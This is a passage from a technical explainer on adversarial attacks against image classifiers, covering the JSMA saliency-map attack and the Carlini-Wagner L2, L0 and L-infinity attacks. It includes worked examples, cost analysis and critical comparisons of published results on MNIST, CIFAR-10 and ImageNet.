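A version that scored single pixels could choose only pixel 3. Raising it to 1 gives logits of 3.5, 1 and 2, and the label is still A. No other pixel qualifies, so the attack fails. The pair scores are:

| Pair | Sum of a | Sum of b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | −4 | 12 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 | −1 | 5 |
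| 1 and 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

The attack raises pixels 1 and 2 to 1, which changes the logits to 3.5, 3 and 0, so the label is still A. The remaining pair, pixels 3 and 4, has a positive score, so the attack raises them too. The logits become 0.5, 5 and 2, and the network outputs B after four pixel changes.

Changing two pixels would have been enough, since raising pixels 1 and 3 gives logits of 4.5, 5 and 2, which flips the label. The score favoured pixel 2 partly because raising it lowers C, although C was never the class that B had to overtake. Pixel 4 was also unnecessary, since raising pixels 1, 2 and 3 produces the label B. The attack changed pixel 4 only because it always changes two pixels at a time.

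### Logits or probabilities

JSMA can use the derivatives of either the logits or the softmax probabilities. Papernot and colleagues used the logits, because the softmax step produced extreme derivative values that made the saliency maps less accurate. They later used the probabilities to attack networks defended with defensive distillation. Carlini and Wagner call the logit and softmax versions JSMA-Z and JSMA-F, respectively. Wiyatno and Xu credit Carlini and Wagner with the logit version, but Papernot and colleagues had already described it in their 2015 paper. Wiyatno and Xu also add a plus or minus sign to the names to show whether the attack raises or lowers pixels, so "JSMA-F" in their tables is the softmax version that lowers pixels.

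JSMA-F uses probabilities instead of logits. Because the probabilities sum to 1, each pixel's derivatives across all classes sum to 0, so b = −a. The two conditions then become one, and the score of a pair becomes (a_p + a_q)². The best pair is therefore the two pixels with the largest derivatives of the target's probability. These pixels also have the largest derivatives of its logarithm, so JSMA-F follows the same cross-entropy gradient as targeted FGSM but changes only two pixels at a time.

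In the worked example, the three class probabilities start at about 0.967, 0.004 and 0.029. The derivatives of B's probability with respect to the four pixels are 0.0119, 0.0078, 0.0116 and 0.0075. JSMA-F picks pixels 1 and 3 and succeeds in one iteration.

JSMA-Z did worse here because it gives every class the same weight, however improbable. Carlini and Wagner describe a pixel that raises the target class's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. JSMA-Z would reject that pixel if considered on its own, although the least likely class would not overtake the target. Weighted and Taylor JSMA, from Combey and colleagues, instead weight each class by its probability.

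JSMA-F has a different weakness, shared with cross-entropy PGD. Its derivatives round to zero when a network is extremely confident, which is how defensive distillation stops it.

Measurements disagree on whether the softmax or the logit version of JSMA changes fewer pixels. Wiyatno and Xu attacked the easiest target class for each image, with no limit on the number of pixels changed. On MNIST the softmax version changed 17.9 pixels on average and the logit version 52.0, and on CIFAR-10 they changed 15.5 and 42.2. Carlini and Wagner, also using the easiest target, found a smaller gap on MNIST, with 17 for softmax and 20 for logits, and the opposite order on CIFAR-10, with 25 for softmax and 20 for logits. The two studies used different networks and code, and neither version is reliably better across them.

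### Two separate costs

Each iteration computes derivatives and searches for the best pair of pixels. The derivatives need only two backward passes. The first, from the target's logit, gives every aᵢ. The second, from the sum of all the logits, gives aᵢ + bᵢ, and subtracting aᵢ gives bᵢ. With the forward pass, which also supplies the label, an iteration takes three passes whatever the number of classes. Changing 32 pixels takes 16 iterations, or 48 passes, plus one to check the final label.

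Common implementations use more backward passes. The attack libraries CleverHans and adversarial-attacks-pytorch both run one per class. Papernot and colleagues derive the Jacobian from the input layer forward, which gives the derivatives for one input pixel at a time. Followed literally, this would take 784 passes through an MNIST network.

The pair search doesn't use the network, but its computation grows with the square of the number of input values. JSMA counts each colour value separately, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values.

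| Image | Input values | Pairs to score | Memory for a full score matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 | 784 | 306,936 | 2.5 MB |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 4,717,056 | 38 MB |
| ImageNet, 299 × 299 × 3 | 268,203 | about 36 billion | 288 GB |

The last column assumes four bytes per entry and a matrix that holds each pair twice, as in CleverHans. Counted this way, the ImageNet image has about 72 billion ordered pairs, or roughly 2³⁶, the figure Carlini and Wagner give for the work in each step. They could not run JSMA on ImageNet and recorded both versions as failing on every image. The failure of JSMA-F was avoidable, because it can find the two largest derivatives in a single pass. For JSMA-Z, scoring the pairs in blocks would solve the memory problem, but the code would still have to score every pair at each iteration.

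*FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes JSMA's computation as proportional to M² × N, for M pixels and N classes. But the work of summing over classes and the work of scoring pixel pairs should be added, because the attack can sum over the classes once per pixel before it forms any pairs. The paper's own timings fit a sum better. An untargeted JSMA that changed up to eight pixels took 11.8 milliseconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 61.2 on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size and ten times as many classes. The time rose about fivefold, while a product would predict tenfold. If the time is a fixed part plus a part proportional to the number of classes, each class takes about 0.55 milliseconds and everything else about 6.3. Two measurements can't confirm that model, but they suggest that most of the time on CIFAR-100 went on derivatives that two backward passes could have supplied.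 On ImageNet, with images of 224 by 224 pixels, the attack ran out of memory on a 24 GB graphics card. A full score matrix for such an image would take about 91 GB.

### The 2015 MNIST experiment

Papernot and colleagues attacked a version of LeNet-5, an early convolutional network for handwritten digits, that classified 99.41% of test images correctly. They took 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets and aimed each image at all nine wrong digits, for a total of 270,000 attacks. They used JSMA-Z with θ = 1 and changed at most 14.5% of the pixels, which allows 56 iterations and 112 changed pixels. They chose this limit because raising it hardly improved the success rate.

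The attack reached the target label in 97.10% of cases, and the rate was almost the same on the three sets. Successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. Including failed attacks, which reached the limit on changed pixels, raises the average to 4.44%.

Lowering pixels worked less well. In 9,000 attempts with θ = −1, the success rate was 64.7%, with 3.62% of pixels changed on average. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing bright pixels leaves the network with less information to classify. A simpler explanation is that most of an MNIST image is already black, so there are few pixels to lower. With the easiest target and no limit, though, Wiyatno and Xu's softmax version succeeded on every MNIST image by lowering about 17 pixels.

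Success also depended on the source and target digits. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, and images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. The hardest targets to reach were 1 and 7, and the easiest were 0, 8 and 9. One would expect this from an attack that can only brighten pixels, since a 1 has fewer strokes than most digits. Papernot and colleagues could predict the difficult cases by counting the zero entries in the first saliency map alone.

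In an analysis they call preliminary, they also added 18,000 adversarial examples to the training data and attacked the retrained network. The attack's success rate fell by 7.2%, and the average number of changed pixels rose by 37.5%.

Later researchers repeated the attack with the CleverHans code and often got lower success rates. Combey and colleagues trained a LeNet-5 with 99.49% test accuracy, and the attack succeeded 87.34% of the time under the same limit. On a second, slightly less accurate network that was closer to the one from 2015, the rate rose to 96.7% on 1,000 test images. They conclude that the two results do not conflict. The comparison also shows that the 97% figure depends on the network attacked. Norton and Qi (2017) built *Adversarial-Playground*, a web tool that demonstrates attacks, and timed JSMA on their own MNIST network.

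| Test | Limit on changed pixels | Success rate | Average pixels changed | Time per adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | 14.5% | 97.1% | 32 | under 1 s |
| Norton and Qi | 10% | 65.8% | – | 0.61 s |
| Norton and Qi | 25% | 87.9% | – | 0.80 s |
| Combey and colleagues, more accurate network | 14.5% | 87.3% | 45 | 0.44 s |

The last of these times is an average over 1,000 images with nine targets each. The attack took 3,964 seconds to process them one by one and about 250 seconds in batches of 1,000, or 0.03 seconds per example. Carlini and Wagner made the CleverHans code 50 times faster without affecting its accuracy, so the published times are weak evidence of how fast the algorithm itself is.

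On CIFAR-10, Combey and colleagues measured 84.91% success with an average of 46 changed values, under a limit of 3.7% of the values, which allowed the same 56 iterations as on MNIST. A CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many values as an MNIST digit, but the attack needed hardly more changes.

Norton and Qi attribute most of JSMA's running time to the pair search. They shortened it by requiring one pixel of each pair to come from a shortlist of those with the best target derivatives. With a shortlist of 15% of the pixels, the time fell to between 0.41 and 0.48 seconds, and the success rate dropped by at most 4.5 percentage points. Doubling the shortlist to 30% barely changed the time, so on images this small most of the remaining time was spent outside the search.

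### Whether people still read the digits

Papernot and colleagues also asked 349 people on Mechanical Turk to look at three images each and say whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. People recognised 97.4% of the unaltered images as digits and named 95.3% correctly. For altered images with up to 14.29% of the pixels changed, which corresponds to the attack's maximum of 112 pixels, the figures were about 95% and 90%. Above that level, people named only 71% correctly.

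Another set of images varied the size of the change to each pixel. People identified the digits about as well as in unaltered images as long as each changed pixel stayed within 0.7 of its original value. At the full change of 1, accuracy was about 90%.

Papernot and colleagues conclude that people "cannot perceive the perturbation", but they only asked participants to name the digit. A person can notice 32 stray white pixels on a black background and still easily read the 4. The narrower finding, that the digit usually stays legible, agrees with the result for ordinary adversarial digits in Sharif and colleagues' later L0 study.

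## The Carlini-Wagner attacks for L2, L0 and L-infinity

Defensive distillation stops JSMA-F, and in 2016 it also stopped L-BFGS, DeepFool and FGSM. It trains one network with its logits divided by a constant T before the softmax, then trains a second network of the same shape on the first network's probabilities, again dividing by T. After training, the second network runs without the division, and its logits are about T times larger than usual. With T = 100, Carlini and Wagner measured logits whose absolute values summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. At that scale, gradients computed from the probabilities round to zero, as they can for PGD with cross-entropy.

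Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for defensively distilled networks with three targeted minimum-norm attacks, one for each norm, that work on the logits. L-BFGS also succeeded when they replaced cross-entropy with their own loss, so the defence had made the loss ineffective, not the solver. Dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T during the attack also made L-BFGS work again but not FGSM, and they could not explain why. The L0 and L-infinity attacks reuse most of the parts of the L2 attack.

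### The L2 objective

Like Szegedy and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner replace the condition on the label with a penalty, but they put the constant c on the loss instead of the distance. The attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

with every coordinate of x + δ between 0 and 1. The loss f is

f(x′) = max(largest logit among the other classes − logit of the target t, −κ).

The parameter κ sets how far the target class's logit must exceed every other logit, and is 0 by default. With κ = 0, the loss f is the amount by which the largest other logit exceeds the target's, or 0 if the target's logit is at least as large. In the four-pixel JSMA example, classes A, B and C start with logits of 5.5, 0 and 2, so f is 5.5 for target B. Raising pixels 1 and 3 to 1 changes the logits to 4.5, 5 and 2, so f falls to 0.

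Once f reaches its minimum, only the distance term has a gradient, so the optimiser shrinks δ until the target class barely leads the others. Then f rises above its minimum, and its gradient moves the image back towards the target class. The image therefore oscillates around the decision boundary, and the attack keeps the closest adversarial example it finds.

### Seven candidate losses

Carlini and Wagner chose this loss by testing seven versions of f on 1,000 random MNIST attacks. The table shows the results for randomly chosen wrong classes. In the formulas, p is the probability of the target class. The "probability gap" is the largest other probability minus p, and the "logit gap" is the same difference in logits. Softplus, log(1 + eᵘ), is a smooth version of max(u, 0).

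| Loss | Success rate | Mean distortion of successes |
|---|---|---|
| f₁: cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 |
| f₂: max(probability gap, 0) | 44% | 3.22 |
| f₃: softplus(probability gap) − log 2 | 44% | 3.47 |
| f₄: max(0.5 − p, 0) | 55% | 4.03 |
| f₅: −log(2p − 2), as printed | 100% | 3.58 |
| f₆: max(logit gap, 0) | 100% | 3.47 |
| f₇: softplus(logit gap) − log 2 | 100% | 3.53 |

The low distortion for f₂ is misleading because the average covers only the 44% of attacks that succeeded, which were presumably the easier ones. For the hardest target class of each image, the success rates of f₂, f₃ and f₄ fell to 18%, 17% and 24%. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless call cross-entropy the worst performer, although it never failed. Its perturbations were about 25% larger than those of f₆.

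Two details of this test are unclear. The printed formula for f₅ is undefined, since it takes the logarithm of 2p − 2, which is never positive. Changing it to −log(2p) would make it differ from cross-entropy only by a constant, which would not explain why f₅ did so much better. The distortions are about twice the average L2 length of 1.76 that the finished attack reaches on MNIST, and closer to its square, 3.1, so the table may list squared lengths. If so, the disadvantage of cross-entropy is nearer 12% than 25%.

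### Why the logit gap works with a constant c

The table gives the length of the best δ under each loss for several values of c. It uses the earlier linear classifier with w = (3, −4, 0), where the nearest point on the boundary is at L2 distance 0.2. With two classes, the logit gap is the classifier's score. Because c now multiplies the loss, its values 0.1, 0.16 and 1 correspond to 10, 6.25 and 1 in the L-BFGS example.

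| c | Length with cross-entropy | Length with the logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.081 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.143 | 0.200 |
| 0.16 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.485 | 0.200 |

Cross-entropy gives the smallest successful change at only one value of c, whereas the logit gap gives it at every value from 0.08 upwards because that loss stops falling at the boundary. For a deep network, the smallest successful change is still the best solution for a large enough c if the logit gap grows at least in proportion to the distance from the region labelled t. Cross-entropy has no such guarantee when the curve of loss against the length of the change bulges upward.

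That applies to the best solution, which gradient descent may not find. Carlini and Wagner ran f₆ on MNIST with c between 0.01 and 100. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations grew longer as c rose. With a large c, the first steps follow whichever direction reduces f fastest and ignore the distance, so the search ends near a more distant part of the boundary. The smallest c that worked gave a perturbation within 5% of the best over all c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

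Losses built on probabilities have a more serious problem. Carlini and Wagner followed straight lines from images to their adversarial examples and found that the target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat around the original image and steep near the boundary. A loss such as f₄ has almost no slope at the start, so c must be enormous to outweigh even a small distance term. As the image approaches the boundary, the slope grows exponentially, and with the same c the loss far outweighs the distance term. In a test of constants from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, f₄ needed an average c of about a million.

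Carlini and Wagner extend this argument to cross-entropy, reporting an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, a rise of about half a million times. Those figures fit the cross-entropy of the correct class, which is nearly flat while the network is confident. The target's cross-entropy is instead steepest at the start, because its gradient with respect to the target's logit is p − 1, where p is the target's probability. This is close to −1 at the original image and about −0.5 at a boundary between two classes. It is unclear which version they tested, because the printed formula for f₁ has the sign for the correct class but the subscript for the target. If they used the target's cross-entropy, the longer perturbations more likely come from two faults that also affect L-BFGS: the attack can reduce the loss by lowering the scores of classes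 that are far from the lead, and it can keep reducing the loss after the label has flipped.

### Keeping pixels in range

L-BFGS-B respects limits on pixel values by itself, but most optimisers do not. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to add the limits:

- Projection: take a step, then clip each pixel to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping changes the image behind the optimiser's back, which can mislead an optimiser that remembers earlier steps.
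- Clipping inside the objective: let δ go anywhere, but clip the image before it enters the network. A pixel that has gone far past 1 then has a zero gradient, so the optimiser cannot tell that moving it back would help.
- Change of variables: optimise a new variable w and set each pixel to ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1.

Carlini and Wagner chose the tanh change of variables, which has the advantage of working with any optimiser. With f₆ and random target classes, it gave a mean distortion of 3.47, lower than the 4.11 for clipping inside the objective but slightly higher than the 3.41 for projection.

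The tanh form has a weakness at the ends of the pixel range, where changing w has little effect. A pixel with value v changes with w at a rate of 2v(1 − v), which is 0.5 for mid-grey and zero for black and white. An exactly black pixel would need w to be minus infinity. Carlini's *l2_attack.py* (2016), a lightly modified copy of the released L2 code, avoids this by shrinking the range by one part in two million, so a black pixel starts at w ≈ −7.60. The attack must raise w to about −1.1 to bring that pixel up to 0.1.

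Moving w that far takes hundreds of steps with Adam, the optimiser Carlini and Wagner use. Adam divides a running average of each coordinate's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. Each step therefore moves a coordinate by roughly the learning rate, here 0.01, however small its gradient is. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took much longer.

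The library adversarial-attacks-pytorch leaves out the shrinking. Its code maps a pixel that is exactly 0 or 1 to an infinite w, where the derivative is zero, so the attack can never change that pixel. This affects most MNIST pixels, which are exactly 0.

### Searching for c

The right c differs from image to image and depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the predicted class but makes the right c about 100 times smaller. Carlini and Wagner use a modified binary search to look for the smallest c for which the attack succeeds.

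In Carlini's L2 code, the search for c tries nine values, starting at 0.001. It multiplies c by 10 after each failure until the attack first succeeds, then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest c known to fail and the smallest known to succeed. If the attack fails at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 and succeeds at 1, the remaining five values narrow the interval's width from 0.9 to about 0.03. Each value gets a fresh run from the original image, and each image in a batch has its own c. A run succeeds if any image it produces has the target label, and the attack returns the closest such image to the original from all the runs.

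Some software skips the search for c. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, suggest fixing c to make the attack faster, and adversarial-attacks-pytorch uses c = 1 for every image because the search takes too long. That code returns the original image if the attack needs a larger c, and may return an adversarial example that is further away than necessary if a much smaller c would work. The success rate from such a run therefore gives little information about the smallest perturbation that would succeed.

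### Confidence, restarts and rounding

With κ above 0, the loss keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by κ. The resulting examples lie further from the original image, and the network misclassifies them more confidently. Carlini and Wagner use κ to make examples that transfer to other networks. Szegedy and colleagues had done this with less control, by scaling perturbations up. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and attacked one of them. The share of examples that also fooled the other network rose linearly with κ, from κ = 0 to nearly 100% at κ = 20. When the second network used defensive distillation, the share reached 100% only at κ = 40. An attacker can therefore break defensive distillation without computing a gradient through the distilled network.

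κ is measured in logits, so the same value means different things for different networks. A lead of 20 is large for a network whose ten logits have absolute values that add up to about 6, but small for one where they add up to 482.

Gradient descent can also settle in a poor local minimum, so Carlini and Wagner start it from several random points around the original image, no further away than the closest adversarial example found so far. Each additional start requires another full run. Carlini's L2 code always starts at the original image, so it is somewhat weaker than the attack in the paper.

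The last step rounds each value to the nearest one that an image file can store. Rounding the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image adds random changes with a typical L2 length of 0.06, about a third of the average length for the easiest target class (0.17). An example found with κ = 0 sits at the decision boundary, so a small shift can return it to the correct class. Carlini and Wagner repair such cases with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time, which they say never failed, and they count successes only after rounding. FGSM with a step of 0.1 rarely has this problem, and JSMA avoids it by setting pixels to 0 or 255.

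### Counting the gradient steps

To compare candidate losses, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each example and ran Adam for 10,000 steps at each value. Attacking one image for one target class therefore took 200,000 gradient steps, or 400,000 forward and backward passes. The benchmark by Cinà and colleagues allows 2,000 passes. Carlini and Wagner's MNIST test alone covered 21 combinations of loss and method for keeping pixels in range on 1,000 examples, for a total of 4.2 billion gradient steps.

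Most of those steps improved the result only slightly. Carlini and Wagner note that in 92% of cases Adam came within 5% of the best result in 1,000 steps, and that they ran 10,000 only for completeness. With 1,000 steps for each of 20 values of c, the attack takes 20,000 gradient steps. Finding the easiest of nine target classes multiplies that total by nine.

Implementations have cut the computation by very different amounts. Carlini's *test_attack.py* (2016), the sample script released with the code, runs the attack on one digit, targeting all nine wrong classes in a single batch, with 1,000 steps per value of c. The attack library Foolbox keeps the 10,000 steps but can stop a run early. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox allows only ten steps and tries several step sizes at each, with up to five halvings and five doublings.

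| Default settings for L2 | Values of c | Steps per value | Most gradient steps per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, tests of losses | 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Carlini, L2 code | 9 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Foolbox | 9 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Carlini, sample script | 9 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 10 | 10 | 100, plus trial steps |
| adversarial-attacks-pytorch | 1 | 50 | 50 |

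The budgets differ by a factor of 4,000, yet researchers can report any of them as the Carlini-Wagner attack. A defence that survives 50 steps at c = 1 may fall to 9,000 steps with a search over c. The shorter settings are not necessarily inefficient, since trying several step sizes gets more out of each gradient. But a result is hard to interpret without knowing the number of steps and how c was chosen.

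Rony (2019) argues in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* that even 9,000 gradient steps are far too many for adversarial training, and proposes a faster replacement.

### The L0 attack

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, because a pixel that moves from 0.001 to 0.002 counts the same before and after. Carlini and Wagner therefore use the L2 attack to decide which pixels matter:

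1. Allow every pixel to change.
2. Run the L2 attack on the allowed pixels only.
3. If it fails, return the adversarial example from the previous round.
4. Otherwise, score each allowed pixel by its gradient times its change, which estimates how much that pixel contributed to lowering f.
5. Freeze the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original value, and return to step 2.

JSMA starts with an empty set and adds pixels to it. It chooses each pixel using the derivatives at the current image and can never remove one it has added. The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack starts from a complete solution and removes pixels, so it can evaluate each pixel alongside all the others that contribute, and each L2 run can adjust the changes to the remaining pixels.

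In the four-pixel example, JSMA-Z changed all four pixels, although two were enough. For the L0 attack with target B, the logit gap between A and B is 5.5 − 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 3x₃ − 2x₄, where x₁ to x₄ are the pixel values. The steps below assume that every L2 run finds the exact minimum.

| Round | Allowed pixels | Smallest L2 change | Contributions | Pixel to freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.63, 0.42, 0.63, 0.42 | 1.90, 0.85, 1.90, 0.85 | 2 (tied with 4) |
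| 2 | 1, 3, 4 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.50 | 2.25, 2.25, 1.00 | 4 |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 0.92, 0.92 | 2.75, 2.75 | 3 (tied with 1) |
| 4 | 1 | none | – | – |

In the fourth round, pixel 1 can close at most 3 points of the 5.5-point gap even at full brightness, so the L2 attack fails and the answer is pixels 1 and 3. When Carlini and Wagner left the gradient out of the score and froze the pixel with the smallest change, the attack ended with 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

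Elimination is also greedy. The attack never unfreezes a pixel, so it stops at a set it cannot reduce further, even though a smaller set may exist among the pixels it froze earlier.

Running the L2 attack once per pixel would take a lot of computation, since an MNIST image could need more than 700 runs. To make this practical, the L0 attack uses a warm start, beginning each L2 run at the previous solution, which usually needs only a small correction after one pixel returns to its original value. The constant c also carries over between runs. The attack starts with a very low c, doubles it after every failure and gives up when c exceeds a fixed limit.

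The released code, Carlini's *l0_attack.py* (2016), departs from the published procedure in two ways that save more time. It stops each L2 run at the first valid solution instead of refining it, and it can freeze several pixels per round. The maximum is 0.3 times the square root of the number still changed, rounded up, which gives nine pixels in the first round if 784 are changed and one per round when eleven or fewer remain. At the maximum rate, going from 784 changed pixels to about 16 would take some 140 rounds instead of 768. A round freezes fewer pixels if one of them contributed more than a small threshold, because the code stops freezing after that pixel.

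The code also takes the absolute values of the gradient and the change before multiplying them. The published rule picks the pixel with the smallest signed product, gᵢ · δᵢ. Taken literally, this rule would freeze the most useful pixel, because a change that lowers f has a negative product.

The last round of the L0 attack often takes the most computation, because the attack stops removing pixels only when the L2 run fails at every value of c. Carlini's L0 code runs up to 1,000 steps per value and doubles c until it reaches 2 million. If c is 1 when the final round begins, the code tries 21 values and runs 21,000 gradient steps without finding an adversarial example. Lowering the limit on c would avoid most of those steps, at the risk of stopping a few pixels too early.

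Carlini and Wagner report that, with warm starts, the L0 attack takes about as long as the L2 attack with a single start on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and much longer on ImageNet. Some of that gap is due to the freezing rule. A 299 by 299 ImageNet image has 89,401 pixels, and even at the fastest permitted rate the code would need around 1,800 rounds to reduce that to a few hundred.

By default, the code freezes all three colour values of a pixel together, following the rule that each pixel counts once. An option freezes them separately to make results comparable with JSMA's count.

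### The L-infinity attack

Gradient descent minimizes the L-infinity norm poorly, even though the norm has a gradient almost everywhere, because that gradient acts only on the coordinate with the largest change. If two coordinates have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, a descent step reduces the first, while the loss f pushes the second further out because the norm does not penalize increasing it. The changes may then be 0.49 and 0.50, so the next step reverses the roles, and the attack oscillates with little progress. Carlini and Wagner tried this directly and got very poor results.

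Their attack replaces the maximum with a threshold τ and penalises every coordinate that exceeds it. It minimises

c · f(x + δ) + Σ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0).

With τ = 0.45, the changes of 0.50 and 0.49 are both penalised, so gradient descent reduces both at once. The printed formula omits the absolute value, so negative changes would go unpenalised. A third-party version based on Foolbox's L2 code, *attack_cw.py*, includes the absolute value.

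The attack starts with τ = 1, which permits any change, and solves the problem. If every coordinate of the solution is below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and solves again from the previous solution. Otherwise, it stops. Lowering τ from 1 to the common CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 takes 33 reductions.

The factor of 0.9 limits the attack's precision. In the linear example with w = (3, −4, 0), the smallest successful L-infinity change is 1/7, or about 0.143. The attack can succeed at τ = 0.150 but must fail at the next value, 0.135, so it may stop at a change about 5% larger than necessary. In general, this error can reach about 11%. A factor closer to 1 reduces it but requires more rounds.

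The constant c also plays a different role than in the L2 attack. Changes smaller than τ add no penalty, so even a tiny c moves the coordinates in whichever direction lowers f. Once a change exceeds τ, the penalty pulls the coordinate back with a gradient of 1, while the loss pushes it outward with c times the gradient of f. As long as c is small enough for the penalty to outweigh the loss, the attack searches within the limit τ, much as a fixed-budget attack searches within ε. A large c lets coordinates exceed τ.

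The L-infinity attack starts with a very low c and doubles it only after failing. When τ is still feasible, the attack can find a solution below it with a low c. Once τ is too small, only a c large enough to outweigh the penalty for exceeding τ will flip the label, so some coordinate ends up above τ and the search ends. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox starts c at 0.00001 and doubles it up to a limit of 20, which allows 21 values.

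*attack_cw.py* arranges the two searches differently. For each of five values of c, it lowers τ as far as it can before moving to the next. When the largest change in a solution is already below τ, it sets τ to that change before multiplying by 0.9, which skips rounds that would succeed anyway. The search ends when τ falls to 1/256, slightly less than one step between pixel values in an image file. Without skipping, one value of c could take 53 rounds of up to 1,000 steps, and all five could take 265,000 gradient steps, more than the 200,000 of the L2 tests. Skipped rounds and early stopping usually keep the total well below that, and Carlini and Wagner describe their own version, which uses warm starts, as about as fast as the L2 attack from a single starting point.

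## The 2017 comparison: success, distortion and time

Carlini and Wagner introduced their three attacks in a paper released in 2016 and published in 2017, where they also compared them with the best earlier attacks. They attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet images that the Inception v3 network had classified correctly. The MNIST network had 99.5% accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network had only 80%, when the best networks reached 95%, because Carlini and Wagner copied the design that the inventors of defensive distillation used. None of the three networks in this first comparison had a defence.

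Each cell below gives the mean distance for the easiest target class, a random one and the hardest one, in that order. Where an attack succeeded less than 100% of the time, the success rate is in brackets and the mean covers only the successes. DeepFool is untargeted, so it has one figure.

| Norm | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini-Wagner | 8.5 / 16 / 33 | 5.9 / 13 / 24 | 48 / 410 / 5,200 |
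| L0 | JSMA-Z | 20 / 56 / 180 (98%) | 20 / 58 / 150 | scored 0% |
| L0 | JSMA-F | 17 / 45 / 100 | 25 / 110 / 240 | scored 0% |
| L2 | Carlini-Wagner | 1.36 / 1.76 / 2.60 | 0.17 / 0.33 / 0.51 | 0.32 / 0.96 / 2.22 |
| L2 | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| L∞ | Carlini-Wagner | 0.13 / 0.16 / 0.23 | 0.0092 / 0.013 / 0.019 | 0.004 / 0.006 / 0.01 |
| L∞ | FGSM | 0.22 / 0.26 (42%) / none (0%) | 0.015 (99%) / 0.029 (51%) / 0.34 (1%) | 0.004 / 0.064 (2%) / none (0%) |
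| L∞ | Iterative gradient sign | 0.14 / 0.19 / 0.26 | 0.0078 / 0.014 / 0.023 | 0.004 / 0.01 (99%) / 0.03 (98%) |

The gap is widest under L0. For a random target on CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack changed 13 pixels on average and JSMA-Z changed 58. Some of that gap may come from the counting rule. Carlini and Wagner write that they relax their whole-pixel rule when comparing with JSMA, which counts colour values, but their table has one figure per attack and no note of which rule applies. If the 13 are whole pixels and the 58 are colour values, the Carlini-Wagner attack could have changed as many as 39 colour values, three per pixel.

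Carlini and Wagner report that their L0 and L2 attacks cause 2 to 10 times less distortion than the best earlier attacks. Under L0, the better version of JSMA in each case caused 2 to about 6 times as much distortion as their attack, and the factor of 10 appears only against JSMA-F. Under L2, DeepFool's changes were 1.6 times as large as theirs on MNIST, 5 times on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 times on ImageNet. In that comparison, DeepFool ran once per image, while Carlini and Wagner ran nine full attacks per image, or 100 on ImageNet, and kept the smallest change.

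The easiest-target figures for CIFAR-10 are lower than they would be for a more accurate network. The network already misclassified about 200 of the 1,000 images, and these need no change when any wrong class counts as success. Excluding them would raise the mean L2 distance from 0.17 to about 0.21.

Under L∞, the iterative gradient-sign method performed nearly as well as the Carlini-Wagner attack. It succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image, and for a random target its changes were 19% larger than the Carlini-Wagner attack's on MNIST and 8% larger on CIFAR-10. For the easiest CIFAR-10 targets it found smaller changes (0.0078 versus 0.0092), although Carlini and Wagner describe their attacks as "never worse". The Carlini-Wagner attack lowers its threshold in coarse steps, which may explain part of the difference.

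For the easiest ImageNet targets, all three L∞ attacks have a mean distortion of 0.004, which is one step on the 0-to-255 scale of image files. No attack that outputs a real image file can achieve lower distortion, so these results can't show which attack is best. Carlini and Wagner claim that an attacker can give an ImageNet image any label by flipping the lowest bit of each pixel. But their mean distortions are 0.006 for random targets and 0.01 for hard ones, or about 1.5 and 2.5 steps, so the claim holds for only some targets.

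### What the success rates mean

Carlini and Wagner count an attack as successful if it produces the target label "no matter how much change was required". For FGSM, they searched over ε and recorded a failure only if no value worked. FGSM's 42% success rate on MNIST therefore means that no point along the gradient-sign direction had the target label for the other 58% of image and target pairs. The successes also include the 1% of CIFAR-10 attacks that reached the hardest target, which needed an average ε of 0.34, about eleven times the common budget of 8/255.

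With no limit on the change, every target is reachable, since an attacker could paste in a photograph of the target class. A success rate below 100% then shows that the search failed and doesn't measure the network's robustness. Success without a limit is therefore a reasonable check on an attack but a poor way to rank attacks for someone with a fixed limit. On CIFAR-10, the mean changes for a random target were 0.013 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.014 for iterative gradient sign, both under half of 8/255. The two attacks might have had nearly the same success rate at a limit of 8/255, but the means alone aren't enough to tell.

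The zeros for JSMA on ImageNet have a different cause. Carlini and Wagner could not run its pair search on images that large.

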